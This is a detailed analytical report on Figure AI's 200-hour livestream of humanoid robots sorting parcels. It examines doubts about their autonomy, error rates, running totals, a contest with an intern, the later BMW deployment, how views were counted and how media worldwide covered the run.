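A live broadcast prevents some common tricks. If the stream was live, as the name tags suggest, Figure could not cut out a bad hour. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*, Dipam Patel, a doctoral researcher at Purdue University, advises checking a video's playback speed because companies often speed up slow robots. Viewers of the stream could do this by comparing the on-screen clock with their own.

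Patel also recommends "a very big pinch of salt" for any demonstration whose makers do not explicitly call it completely autonomous. Figure repeatedly made that claim about its livestream, but watching for longer cannot settle whether it was true. The video could not show data passing over a robot's wireless link or an employee sitting at a screen in the next room, and an automatic reset looks the same as one that somebody starts by pressing a button.

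The simplest decisive test would be for Figure to switch off the wireless link for an hour on camera while an outside engineer checked that no other control signal got through. If, as Figure claims, all the computing happens on the robot, it should keep sorting. Figure might have to schedule the test between handovers, because a robot low on charge has to signal for a replacement and may use the same link to do it.

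An independent observer with free access to the building could look for operators, but would have to stay for the whole shift to rule out an occasional helper. Network logs would show whether movement commands were coming in from outside. Outgoing video would be weak evidence of remote control, because Figure collects camera data for training anyway. Control logs recording the origin of every movement command would be more useful, if Figure had not altered them. An auditor could check for alterations by feeding a sample of the recorded camera images and sensor readings into Helix-02 and comparing its output with the movements in the video.

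No outlet reported such a check. Humanoid.guide pointed out that the evidence came from Figure rather than an independent benchmark or a customer.

The argument about staged demonstrations continued after the stream. On 18 November 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that most humanoid demonstrations so far had been staged and relied on preprogrammed movements, Notebookcheck reports. He claimed that just moving the table would confuse a robot told to pick up an apple. Five days later Adcock posted a video in which a Figure 03 picked up an apple, somebody moved the table, and the robot picked up the apple again. Musk's charge is different from the claim that hidden operators controlled the robots. It fits the package stream poorly, because a fixed sequence of movements could not have handled parcels lying in different positions. The apple video was a short clip that Figure chose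 to publish, so it is weaker evidence of autonomy than a long live run.

### Howard's criticism and the mistakes on the belt

Ayanna Howard, a roboticist and the dean of engineering at Ohio State University, focused on the robots' mistakes. Howard told Business Insider that the run was impressive because it seemed to have gone on so long without a failure. But according to Humanoid Guide's account of the interview, Howard thought the robots still looked more like a "science project" than machines ready for a logistics operation. Howard had seen packages go onto the belt with the barcode facing the wrong way, and a robot knock one off the conveyor. Timm had also seen a soft package fall off the side on the first afternoon.

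Howard also objected to the task itself. Turning a parcel over and putting it down is one small part of sorting, and a real logistics centre requires a much wider range of perception and handling, including dealing with problems. A long run without a torn label or a jammed belt doesn't show whether a robot could cope with one. AI Brief's *Figure AI turns a package-sorting robot into a 24-hour livestream test* (2026), another summary of the Business Insider article, reports that Howard considered the robots far from fully autonomous workers in such a centre. The Rundown Robotics later attributed the "science project" comparison to "robotics experts", but the phrase seems to have come from Howard alone.

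Other viewers disagreed about how often the robots made mistakes. In the discussion after Timm's messages, Karim Virani said he had seen one error in five minutes and thought the robots very accurate. Messerschmidt replied that he had seen several boxes go down the wrong way. The robots sorted about 107 packages every five minutes, so Virani's one error is a rate of just under 1 percent, but with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as about 5 percent. Both men may be right if the misplaced boxes came round in bunches. Virani could also have missed labels on the far side of a box, hidden from the camera.

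On 15 May, Adcock said Figure was aiming for a 90 percent success rate when packages flip for barcode scanning, according to The Star. This is odd, because the company had reported about 95 percent in June 2025. The new goal may apply only to packages that need turning over, which would exclude the easy ones that already lie barcode down. The higher speed may also have reduced accuracy, as it seems to have done slightly in the 2025 tests. Or Bloomberg's short paraphrase may have left out a condition that Adcock mentioned.

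The Machine Herald found one further number, a "breakage rate" of 0.3 percent in a report by BigGo Finance, but could not find it in any other outlet or in Figure's own material. It is unclear whether it refers to damaged packages, dropped ones or something else. At the pace of the livestream, the various numbers would mean very different amounts of extra work:

| Number | What it describes | Packages affected per hour |
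|---|---|---|
| 95 percent correct | Figure's result of June 2025, with the older robot | about 64 |
| 90 percent correct | Adcock's goal of May 2026, if it covered every package | about 129 |
| One error in five minutes | Virani's observation | about 12 |
| 0.3 percent "breakage" | BigGo Finance, unconfirmed | about 4 |

Even the 90 percent rate might be tolerable in some warehouses. If each correction took three seconds, a person would spend about six and a half minutes an hour correcting 129 packages. A warehouse could also send unread packages through again. If the robot got nine out of ten right on each pass, and its misses were random, only 1 percent would still be unread after two passes. But the sideways boxes suggest that the misses were not random, so the robot may well miss the same box again.

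### The case for endurance

Virani had called the stream just a repeatability test but still found it impressive. On this view, the robots' ability to keep going matters more than their errors or the narrow task. Humanoids had been picking up objects on video for years, but mostly in short clips, which can miss faults that emerge over long operation, such as overheating motors, worn fingers and software that slowly loses track of its surroundings. AI Productivity's *Figure AI Ran Its Robots Nonstop for 8 Days* adds that Figure's willingness to risk an embarrassing public shutdown was evidence of how reliable the company thought its robots were.

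The stream was a clearer advance for Figure than for the industry. When asked about it, Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the rival Agility Robotics, replied, "Congratulations. We did that two years ago." Agility's humanoid, Digit, already worked for customers including Amazon and the logistics company GXO. Hurst has an obvious interest in the comparison, and a deployment at a customer's site differs from a continuous run that anyone can watch. But work for paying customers addresses Howard's objection more directly than another day of sorting at Figure's headquarters could.

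Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Ars Technica that the real measure of a robot is "quantitative, large-scale evaluations" in real-world environments. The livestream was large in scale, with tens of thousands of placements in the first two days, but it took place at a single prepared station, and the quantities Figure published were running time and packages handled.

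### What "zero failures" counted

Figure counted only events that stopped the work as failures, so the robots could make mistakes and still have "zero failures". heise online reports that Adcock announced no failures over the whole run of about 200 hours, but also that robots dropped a package on the floor or placed one badly. Figure did not count pauses or automatic resets either.

heise online opened its article with "200 hours without a hardware problem", which goes further than the reported claim. A robot with a hardware problem could leave without ending the clean record, as Frank may have done on the second day. Figure's statements about downtime varied a little. After 30 hours the company reported no downtime, according to Jungco, while on 15 May Adcock spoke of "almost no downtime".

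Stoppages matter on a production line because one stopped station can hold up everything behind it, but factories usually measure more than stoppages. A common measure, overall equipment effectiveness, multiplies the share of planned time a machine runs, its speed relative to a target and the share of its output that is correct. A station that never stopped and kept to its target speed, but placed 10 percent of its labels the wrong way, would score 90 percent. In its announcements, Figure reported running time and speed but not the share of packages placed correctly.

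When AI Productivity wrote about the run afterwards, Figure had published no detailed uptime statistics or error rates. The Machine Herald had found no rate of misplaced parcels and no detailed description of the package mix. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robot demonstrates 8-hour warehouse shift* lists the extent of human supervision among the missing details. Packages that fell off the belt, for example, could rejoin the loop only if somebody or something picked them up. If Figure's employees did it, the station needed a little human help even on a day with zero failures.

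## The contest with an intern and the end of the run after 200 hours

Figure kept the robots sorting through the weekend, and Adcock continued to post totals from the counter. According to Traders Union's *Brett Adcock*, he reported more than 63,000 packages after just over 50 hours. OODA Loop's *Figure AI's humanoid robots sort 88,000 packages in 72 hours* gives the next round total in its title, and The Machine Herald collected several more from other outlets, including two exact counts.

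### Running totals after the first day

| Running time | Packages | Average since the start | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 26 hours | 33,137 | 2.82 seconds | The Machine Herald |
| 30 hours | 38,000 | 2.84 seconds | Jungco |
| over 50 hours | over 63,000 | 2.86 seconds | Traders Union |
| about 72 hours | 88,000 | 2.95 seconds | OODA Loop |
| 81 hours | 101,391 | 2.88 seconds | The Machine Herald |
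| 200 hours | 249,560 | 2.89 seconds | heise online |

The robots sorted 249,560 packages in 200 hours, which works out to an average of 2.89 seconds each. The Asia Business Daily gives the rate as 1,248 packages an hour.

The small differences between the rows mean little because most of the times and several of the counts are rounded. Somebody probably read the 88,000 off the counter an hour or two before the 72-hour mark, which would explain why the robots appear to slow to 3.17 seconds per package between hours 50 and 72 and then speed up to 2.42 over the next nine hours. The Star's report of Adcock's Bloomberg interview says the robots were only approaching 60,000 at around 50 hours, which is probably also a slightly older reading.

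Based on the exact counts, the robots averaged 2.90 seconds per package from hour 26 to hour 81, and 2.89 from hour 81 to the end. The last five days were no slower than the two before them, so there is no sign that overheating motors or worn fingers were gradually slowing the station.

The robots were a little slower over the whole run than on the first day, though. The Polymarket prices implied a pace of between 2.74 and 2.81 seconds per package for the first eight hours. At that pace the final count would have been between about 256,000 and 262,000, so the station fell short by roughly 7,000 to 13,000 packages, or five to ten hours of work. Slightly slower movements, more frequent resets or longer stops could each explain the shortfall. Several hours of stops seem the least likely, because a viewer would probably have reported an idle belt.

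Individual interruptions also have little effect on a long average. By the end of the run, an hour-long stop would have raised the average time per package by only about 0.014 seconds. The 200-hour total is therefore good evidence of the station's output over a week, but not of whether it ever paused.

Several robots shared the 200 hours. An equal split would have given three robots about 67 hours each, or five robots 40 hours each. Figure could also replace a robot that was wearing out before the wear affected the pace.

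### "Man vs. Machine"

On Sunday 17 May, the fifth day of the run, Adcock wrote on X, "We got bored. Time for Man vs. Machine." Figure then livestreamed a contest between the robots and one of its interns, Aime. Both sides did the job the robots had been doing since Wednesday, and whoever placed more packages in ten hours would win.

BeInCrypto's *Human Intern Beats Figure AI's Humanoid Robot in 10-Hour Contest* reports that Aime took meal breaks and paid rest breaks, as California labour law requires. The robots took turns, so they kept sorting throughout. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoid robot nearly matches intern in sorting test* reports that they swapped about every hour. ForkLog describes one swap after about an hour and the next more than three hours later, which would better fit a four-hour battery.

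The robots took the lead around the fifth hour, after Aime went to the bathroom. According to ProPakistani (2026), he later regained it. He finished with 12,924 packages to the robots' 12,732, a lead of 192, or about nine minutes of sorting at the robots' pace.

Adcock gave the averages as 2.79 seconds per package for Aime and 2.83 for the robots. Both match the totals, since dividing ten hours (36,000 seconds) by the two counts gives 2.786 and 2.828. The robots worked about 2 percent faster than their average for the whole run, so Figure does not seem to have sped them up much for the contest.

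Aime's calculated average of 2.79 seconds per package includes his breaks, so he must have been faster than that while he was at the belt. The reports do not give the length of his breaks, but California requires at least a 30-minute meal break and two ten-minute rest breaks in a ten-hour shift. If he took only these breaks, he placed a package every 2.55 seconds while working, about a tenth less time than the robots needed.

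The breaks may also explain the change of lead better than one trip to the bathroom. California employers must start the meal break before the end of the fifth hour. The robots would have sorted about 636 packages during a half-hour lunch, enough to erase nearly all the lead that Aime could have built up by then at 2.55 seconds per package. ForkLog writes that he tired and slowed down, as people had expected. He cannot have slowed very much, since he sorted 192 more packages than the robots after they drew level.

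### An uneven match

Aime worked alone against several robots. A closer comparison would be two or three people taking turns, with someone always at the belt. At 2.55 seconds per package, they would have placed about 14,100, nearly 1,400 more than the robots. They might have done even better, since each could rest between turns.

But Aime had to keep up his pace for only one day. Adcock joked afterwards that the intern's sore left forearm was "basically broken", and BeInCrypto mentions blisters on his fingers. The robots carried on sorting after he stopped. Few people could work like that two days in a row, so the three seconds Adcock gives as the human average is probably closer to a pace that workers can sustain. An intern competing in public for his own company also has more reason to hurry than someone on an ordinary shift.

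Over a week the robots' advantage is much larger. At the livestream's average rate, a station running day and night would place about 210,000 packages in seven days. Someone working 40 hours at Aime's contest pace would place about 52,000, so the station's two or three robots would do the work of roughly four such people.

Humanoid Guide points out that the published result leaves out error rates, how often anyone intervened and how the mix of parcels affected each side. Errors could easily matter more than the margin of 192 packages, which is only 1.5 percent of the robots' total. If the robots misplaced 5 percent of their labels, as Figure's older model did in June 2025, they placed about 640 packages incorrectly, and Aime's lead in correctly placed packages would have been several times larger if he made few mistakes. If he got careless as he hurried, the robots may have placed more packages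 correctly than he did.

Adcock said, "This is the last time a human will ever win." Humanoid Guide advises readers to treat this as a company's prediction. It is plausible for a repeat under the same rules, since the robots needed to be only 1.5 percent faster to win, and Figure had cut the average time per package by about 30 percent since June 2025. Traders Union reports that Adcock had also announced in April that the design of Figure's next robot, the F.04, was final. To beat a team of rested people, the robots would need to raise output by about 11 percent, which is harder but not obviously out of reach. The prediction is much less safe for other kinds of sorting, where the parcels vary more and mistakes count.

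### How the stream ended

Figure chose to end the run. The Asia Business Daily reports that developers and other staff counted down as the clock approached 200 hours, then opened champagne. The robot at the belt stopped work, raised both arms and walked out of the work area. Human Progress, quoting Interesting Engineering, reports that the robots finished without a hardware failure, though that claim probably comes from Figure itself.

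The Asia Business Daily dates the broadcast from 14 to 22 May and calls this local time, but the dates fit Korean time. The robots started in San Jose, California, on the morning of Wednesday 13 May, so the 200 hours ended there between about 5:30 and 6:15 p.m. on Thursday 21 May. Seoul is 16 hours ahead, so the start and end each fell a day later there.

After 50 hours, Traders Union reported that Figure aimed to run the robots until failure. At 72 hours, OODA Loop wrote that the stream would continue until a robot physically broke down. heise online describes 200 hours as the last of several extensions but does not say when Figure chose it.

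Figure ended the run at 200 hours with its clean record intact, at least as it counted failures. If that count is right, the run is strong evidence that the station stops no more than once every 67 hours on average. The first day alone could support a limit of only once every eight hours. A run to breakdown would have been more useful to a buyer, who needs to know which part fails first, after how many hours, and how long the repair takes. If Frank left on the second day because of a fault, Figure may already have had some of this information.

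### Parcels in Guangzhou

Ten days after the stream ended, *China's Humanoid Robots Can Sort 1,200 Parcels an Hour* (Ticong, 2026) described how China Post was using the M7, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company RobotEra, at its Jianggao postal centre in Guangzhou. Each robot could reportedly sort up to 1,200 parcels an hour, or one every three seconds.

Figure's station averaged slightly more than that, with handovers included, while "up to" suggests that the Chinese number is a maximum. But China Post's robots were handling real mail. The M7 is also only an upper body, built to work at a fixed place on the line, similar to what the HomeBrew Robotics Club member had proposed instead of Figure's walking robots.

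The Guangzhou centre processes an average of 6.5 million items a day, according to Chinese state media, and more than 10 million at its busiest. At the average rate, it handles as many items in 55 minutes as Figure's robots did in 200 hours. If each item needed handling just once, matching that rate would take about 226 robots working day and night at the full 1,200 items an hour. The centre also uses robotic arms and unmanned forklifts, and Ticong does not give the number of humanoids.

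### The Figure 03 at BMW

About a month after the livestream, BMW announced that the Figure 03 would start work at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The Robot Report's *BMW Group deploys Figure 03 humanoid after tests with previous version* (2026) dates the announcement to the week before 29 June.

The older Figure 02 had worked in the plant's body shop in 2025, putting sheet-metal parts in place for welding. BMW says it supported the production of more than 30,000 cars over ten months, and The Machine Herald reports that it placed more than 90,000 parts. The package station reached that many placements in about three days. The difference is probably due more to the jobs than to the robots, because a robot that loads parts for welding has to wait for the rest of the line.

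The new job is called sequencing. Parts for different cars arrive unsorted in large containers, but the assembly workers need them in the order the cars come down the line. Torka explains in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that the Figure 03 picks the parts out and sorts them into a trolley. The trolley goes to a collection point, and an automated train or transport robot takes the parts to the workers who fit them.

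The BMW work is a harder test than the livestream in several ways. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) describes the robot grasping thin-walled parts with both hands while shifting its feet to keep its reach and balance, then setting each part in the correct slot. The robot also pulls the heavy cart. On the livestream, the robots needed their legs for little more than leaning, turning and walking to the charger. A mistake could also be more serious at BMW, because a part in the wrong slot may reach a worker who is about to fit it to a car.

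Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* calls this BMW's first use of a humanoid in a logistics workflow at any of its plants. But Figure called it a "first demonstration", and BMW wrote that development was continuing in parallel at the plant and at Figure. Neither company gave the number of robots, the hours they worked, their speed or their error rate. Jungco had written during the livestream that buyers would want safety, uptime and cost data from a real warehouse or factory, and the announcements contained none.

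Ulrich Wieland, who runs production control and logistics at BMW Manufacturing, called the first Spartanburg arrangement a pilot, which settled the question Adcock had avoided in June 2025.

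## How many people watched, and how media around the world reported it

TechRadar reported that Figure's original video on X had 10 million views by about 17 May, four days into the run. When a Notebookcheck reporter checked the livestream around 21 May, a little over 1,000 people were watching. Both numbers can be right because the view total includes every brief look over several days, not just the people watching at one moment.

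### The published figures

The earliest audience figures come from Business Insider's report, which Humanoid Guide retold. The latest come from *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026), published by the Tunisian site Noqta.

| Time | Audience | Platform | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| first 8 hours, 13 May | over 1.5 million views | X | Humanoid Guide |
| 24 hours, 14 May | over 3 million views | X | Humanoid Guide |
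| about 17 May | 10 million views of the original video | X | TechRadar |
| about 21 May | over 1,000 watching at once | probably YouTube | Notebookcheck |
| 22 May | over 10 million views | not stated | Noqta |

In its first eight hours, the video gained nearly 190,000 views an hour on X. Over the next 16 hours the rate halved to about 94,000. If TechRadar read the same counter, the video then gained about 97,000 views an hour for the next three days, a steady rate for footage of one repetitive task. TechRadar's number covers only the original video. Adcock published further posts during the run, including the "Day 2" announcement, so the total on X may have been higher than 10 million.

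El Output mentioned only "hundreds of thousands of views" and did not name a platform. Its article also gives a package count from after the 27-hour mark, when X already showed more than three million views, so its reporter was most likely looking at YouTube.

Several reports treated views as viewers. The Bloomberg article that The Star carried said the stream "drew millions of viewers", and The Rundown Robotics used both "millions of viewers" and "millions of views" in the same newsletter. Market Briefs' *Figure AI Just Ran Humanoid Robots For 30 Hours Straight* (2026) joked that the robots had "out-rated most of cable news". Television ratings usually estimate the average number of people watching, so the comparable figure for the stream is its audience at one moment, which was far smaller than the number of views.

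### How X and YouTube count a view

X counts views in two ways, and neither requires the viewer to pay much attention. According to X's *About view counts*, a post gains a view whenever a logged-in user sees it in the main feed, in search results or on a profile. Someone who sees it on a computer and again on a phone adds two views, and authors' views of their own posts also count. A user could therefore add to the total for Adcock's post by scrolling past it without watching any of the stream.

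X's standard for a video view is slightly stricter than for a post view. X's *Media Studio Analytics* sets the minimum at two seconds with at least half of the player visible, for both live broadcasts and uploaded videos. The robots took longer than two seconds to sort one package. X also combines the views from every post containing the same video, according to its developer documentation, so reposts could raise the number. None of the reports specifies whether it used the post count or the video count.

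X does not count views of posts embedded in other websites, which is how many readers of news articles would have seen the robots, and its video metric excludes anyone who is not logged in. The audience could therefore have been larger than ten million, though repeat views and people scrolling past probably inflated the number by more than these gaps reduced it.

YouTube used a different rule during the broadcast, counting a view when someone clicked to watch or stayed past the first few seconds. YouTube (2026) now calls this measure an "engaged view". Digiday reported that the company had earlier refused to explain how it counted ordinary views because spammers could have used the details to cheat. YouTube also removes views it considers low quality. *How engagement metrics are counted* gives the example of one person playing the same video in several tabs or on several devices, so someone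 who watched the livestream on two screens might have counted once.

On 24 August 2026, three months after the run ended, YouTube began counting a view from the first frame. NewscastStudio's *YouTube changes how views are counted across all video formats* (2026) reports that the new rule covers live streams and that YouTube expected public counts to rise faster. A total taken from YouTube in the autumn would therefore combine views during the broadcast, counted under the old rule, with any replays since 24 August, counted under the new one.

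YouTube's *See your live stream's metrics* lists a stream's peak concurrent viewers, the most people or devices watching at the same moment, separately from its total views and average view length. The number of people watching at once equals the number arriving each second multiplied by the average number of seconds they stay. Ten million views spread evenly over four days come to about 29 a second. If people stayed for ten seconds on average, fewer than 300 would be watching at a typical moment. An average of 35 seconds would give about 1,000, and two minutes about 3,500.

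This calculation does not measure how long people stayed. Notebookcheck named YouTube as its source, whereas the 10 million views were on X, and interest had probably faded after eight days. *Viral Stream Figure 03*, on the Ukrainian technology site Hi-Tech.ua, reports that thousands of people watched at once at some points. No report gives the average viewing time or the number of different viewers, so nobody outside Figure and the platforms can tell how many of the 10 million views came from people who actually watched.

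### Why people kept watching

Reporters explained the appeal mostly from their own experience of the stream. TechRadar's reporter found it "quite hypnotic", and El Output pointed to the constant rhythm. Notebookcheck attributed the appeal to the monotony and small delays, but was also impressed by how easily the robot turned a box between its fingers to find the barcode. Hi-Tech.ua distinguished the stream from the long videos of rain, fireplaces and aquariums that people leave on to relax. It suggested that viewers were watching a robot take over work that had long seemed exclusively human, and found this both charming and disturbing.

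The mistakes gave viewers something to look out for. El Output described the robot dropping a package and moving on to the next without picking it up, where a person would have stopped to tidy up. Hi-Tech.ua reported that the robot sometimes seemed to "think" before handling an awkward parcel. Figure could not edit out these moments, and El Output thought they made the demonstration more believable.

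Suspense may have brought people back. The Rundown Robotics opened its newsletter of 18 May with Figure's promise to keep going until something broke. A breakdown was unlikely in any particular minute, so the possibility gave viewers little reason to stay for hours but a good reason to check the next day whether the robots were still working. Timm did roughly this, reporting in two messages to the mailing list, sent about 25 hours apart, how close the run was to its next full day. Timm also enjoyed smaller events, and wrote that it was "kinda fun to see a bot just pass by in the background".

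No outlet surveyed the viewers, so all of this is guesswork about the wider audience. People who wrote about the stream had usually watched more of it than someone who paused on it for two seconds while scrolling. Some may also have been more interested in joking about the robots than in the robots themselves. TechRadar quotes a Reddit user who wrote that the robots were "stealing jobs from warehouse workers AND streamers".

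### A Norwegian precedent

Norwegian television had already shown that many people will watch a long broadcast in which little happens. In June 2011 the public broadcaster NRK broadcast live the voyage of a Hurtigruten coastal ship from Bergen to Kirkenes, near the Russian border. The broadcast lasted 134 hours, 42 minutes and 45 seconds, according to Cruise Industry News (2020). Figure's livestream lasted about 65 hours longer. Programmes of this kind became known as slow television.

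NewsInEnglish.no (2011) reported that 692,000 people were watching at midnight on the Sunday, as the ship sailed in and out of the narrow Trollfjord with about two and a half days of the trip left. *Television from the periphery* (Puijk, 2024), a study of NRK's slow television, reports later peaks of more than one million viewers, in a country of five million people. The Local reports that 3.2 million watched at least part of the broadcast. One of them, 82-year-old Knut Grimeland, told NRK that he had dozed on the sofa and not gone to bed for five days.

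The 3.2 million people who watched NRK's Hurtigruten broadcast can't be compared directly with the three million views that Figure's stream collected in a day, because one person could add many views on X. At its peak, NRK had several hundred times as many viewers as the thousand or so that Notebookcheck found watching Figure's stream at once. Even the few thousand simultaneous viewers that Hi-Tech.ua described would be well under one percent of NRK's peak. The comparison with Notebookcheck's count is somewhat unfair to Figure, because Notebookcheck looked near the end of the run and probably saw only one platform's audience.

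Figure's stream would not have met the Norwegian producers' own definition of slow television. Puijk reports that they require a programme to last as long as the event it shows, have genuine content and high production values, and be made for television. They explicitly exclude webcam-style internet streams, and Figure used one view of one workstation. Like slow television, Figure's stream ran uncut and had no dramatic climax. Puijk treats the lack of a climax as the main difference between slow television and live sport. Figure's stream became more like sport as it went on, with its running score, the bets on Polymarket and the contest with the intern.

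A survey that Puijk describes also suggests that slowness itself may be a minor attraction. In 2017, 537 Norwegians who had watched slow television rated their reasons for watching, apparently on a scale from one to four. Pictures of nature scored 3.1, live broadcast 2.6 and the slow pace 2.1. Figure's stream had no scenery, so the score for live broadcast is the more useful comparison. A recording of the same parcels would have had no suspense, and viewers would have had more reason to suspect editing.

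The survey's findings do not apply directly to Figure's audience. Slow television in Norway appeals most to older people. 61 percent of those over 60 watched at least "quite a lot", compared with 23 percent of those under 30. It also often shows places that viewers know. Nearly half of all respondents rarely or never watched it, mainly because they found it boring, too slow or uninteresting. Many people who scrolled past the robots presumably felt the same.

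NRK's audience could influence what appeared on screen too. Viewers wrote about 45,000 messages in the voyage's official chat, some asking for music or a particular camera angle, and the production team replied. As word spread, people gathered in the harbours to sing, dance and wave flags, and these performances became a popular part of the programme. Figure similarly put viewers' names on its robots, which signalled to regular viewers that the company was paying attention to them.

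### What reporters in different countries looked for

Most of the reports described the same basic facts, but chose different reasons why their readers should care. Ten of them, from seven countries, compare as follows:

| Report | Country | Main angle | What it added to Figure's own statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Insider, retold by Humanoid Guide | United States | readiness for real logistics work | two roboticists and an investor |
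| Bloomberg, carried by The Star | United States | autonomy and Figure's business | questions to Adcock |
| Fox News | United States | effects on deliveries and jobs | general questions for buyers |
| TechRadar | Britain | whether the run was real | own viewing and online comments |
| heise online | Germany | technical endurance | own screenshot |
| Asia Business Daily | South Korea | part-time parcel jobs | details and comments from the stream |
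| The Financial News | South Korea | jobs at Coupang | details and comments from the stream |
| Hi-Tech.ua | Ukraine | why people watched | viewers' reactions |
| ProPakistani | Pakistan | the intern's victory | comparison with office work |
| El Output | Spain | meaning for European employers | mistakes seen on the stream |

Bloomberg paid the most attention to Figure as a business. Adcock told Bloomberg that the factory was making 60 to 70 robots a week, and that the main obstacles were manufacturing capacity and data for training the neural networks. He said money was not a problem because Figure had more than $1 billion in cash. Fox News wrote for people who would probably not buy a humanoid soon but might get parcels faster, or work in a warehouse that changed its night shifts.

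The two South Korean newspapers worried most directly about jobs, especially the casual parcel work that many of their readers would know. El Output discussed employment too, but more from an employer's side. It suggested that a humanoid might suit Spain's many small and medium-sized firms because their premises are already built for people. It also gave the opposing argument that a machine designed only for parcels would be simpler, more stable and probably cheaper.

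ProPakistani concluded from the contest that physical work looked safer than desk work, almost the reverse of the Korean fears. It contrasted a tired intern's win over the robots with a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, that AI could automate many office tasks within 12 to 18 months. The contest is weak evidence for this conclusion because the intern won by so little and the robots could carry on the next day.

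In India, Moneycontrol focused on sustained work and doubts about remote control, according to a Humanoid.guide summary dated 17 May. The summary still described the run as lasting eight hours.

### How much came from Adcock

The performance numbers in all ten reports came from Figure, through Adcock's statements, the on-screen counter or the contest results. Nobody else had measured the run. The reports differed more in how they used the company's account.

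Business Insider was the only one of the ten outlets to consult outside experts. It asked Howard, whose criticism was about accuracy and the narrow task, and reported the reaction of Hurst, Agility's co-founder. It also quoted Coors-Blankenship on the looping belt. Someone at five other outlets appears to have looked at the stream or its recording. TechRadar's reporter was the most open about this, admitting to watching only part of the eight hours. The two Korean newspapers described handovers and stuck robots in detail, El Output reported dropped packages, and heise online illustrated its article with its own screenshot.

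The remaining outlets are Bloomberg, Fox News, ProPakistani and Hi-Tech.ua. Bloomberg at least asked Adcock about the accusation that the robots were teleoperated, while ProPakistani reproduced his post and followed it closely in its account of the contest. Hi-Tech.ua does not name its sources, but it probably draws on Notebookcheck's article, because its description is very similar and also mentions the "almost human precision" of the sorting.

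Reporters could check some claims by watching the stream. Within a few minutes they could see errors, handovers and the rough pace, and the Korean reports record details that Adcock did not mention. But reporters watching from Seoul or Madrid could not tell any better than other viewers whether someone off camera had helped. Business Insider's experts were not much better placed to judge this, because they were also commenting from outside the building.

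### Where the reports went wrong

The most common mistake was to place the robots in a warehouse. They were at Figure's headquarters, as Humanoid Guide and Notebookcheck correctly reported. Asia Business Daily described a "logistics warehouse" and an actual industrial environment, and Hi-Tech.ua described a warehouse in San Jose. The Financial News came closer, calling the place "a kind of fictional worksite" resembling a Coupang centre. OODA Loop reported that the robots sorted packages "into the correct bins", but they laid every package on the same belt.

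Some of this is loose wording. "Warehouse work" is a fair name for the job wherever a robot does it, and Humanoid Guide itself used the heading "24-hour warehouse test". But readers who believed the robots were in a working warehouse would reasonably assume that a customer had accepted them and that real deliveries depended on the result.

The error also entered an international database. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about harm from AI. OECD's *AI-Powered Humanoid Robots Spark Job Loss Concerns in US Logistics Warehouses* (2026) lists the stream as a hazard, meaning that it could plausibly lead to harm, in this case job losses. An AI system wrote the entry, which describes the robots as working "in a warehouse". The classification does not depend on that detail, but a researcher who relied on the entry would be misled about how far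 Figure had progressed.

Reports also differed on the start date. Asia Business Daily gave 14 May, which was correct in Korean time. Noqta gave the same date, but it was still the evening of 13 May in Tunisia when the stream began, so a time difference does not explain the error. Noqta may have copied the date or confused the start with Adcock's "Day 2" post.

Because the run kept going, articles went out of date almost as soon as they appeared. TechRadar was still reporting plans for a 24-hour test after the robots had passed 24 hours. Fox News described a run of just over 24 hours in an article that advertises an online class on 13 June, so it probably appeared after the run had ended. Jungco treated the first 17 hours as an earlier livestream that the "latest run" had built on, but both were part of a single livestream.

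The robots each report named also depended on its date, so Benzinga and heise online each listed only some of them. Noqta still gave the original three names on 22 May, though at least five robots had worked at the belt by then. El Output named three robots but credited just one with processing more than 17,000 packages in about 13 hours, which had taken several robots.

Reports gave two reasons for the extension. Notebookcheck attributed it to unexpectedly high viewer interest. heise online gave Adcock's explanation that Figure continued because the first day had passed without a failure. Both could have influenced the decision, since millions of views gave the company a reason to continue, but Adcock's quoted statement mentions only the lack of failures.

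Market Briefs also introduced a serious error by attributing the "science project" remark to an Agility executive speaking in San Francisco. Humanoid Guide, working from the same Business Insider report, attributes it to Howard and quotes a different remark by Hurst at the San Francisco event. Market Briefs seems to have confused the two. The mistake turned an academic's criticism into a competitor's, which readers would have more reason to discount.

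Translation could also mislead readers. The English version of Hi-Tech.ua's article calls "autonomy" the robot's weak point, but the next sentence, about recharging, makes clear that this means battery life. A hurried reader might have taken the word as evidence of remote control.

### From June to December

Fox News wrote that companies would need data on failure rates and maintenance, and evidence from someone other than Figure, before buying such robots. It presented the run as a sign that humanoids were moving from short clips to longer workplace trials, but not as proof that they were ready for a busy warehouse floor.

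By autumn, headlines about Figure concerned Adcock's wider plans. In a September opinion piece for TechRadar, *Quote of the day by Figure AI founder and CEO Brett Adcock*, Afifi-Sabet (2026) discussed his statement that "We're building a new species here". Koetsier (2026), in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*, reported his announcements at a company meeting in November. Later that month, when Musk dismissed most humanoid demonstrations as staged, Adcock responded with a new video of a robot picking up an apple.
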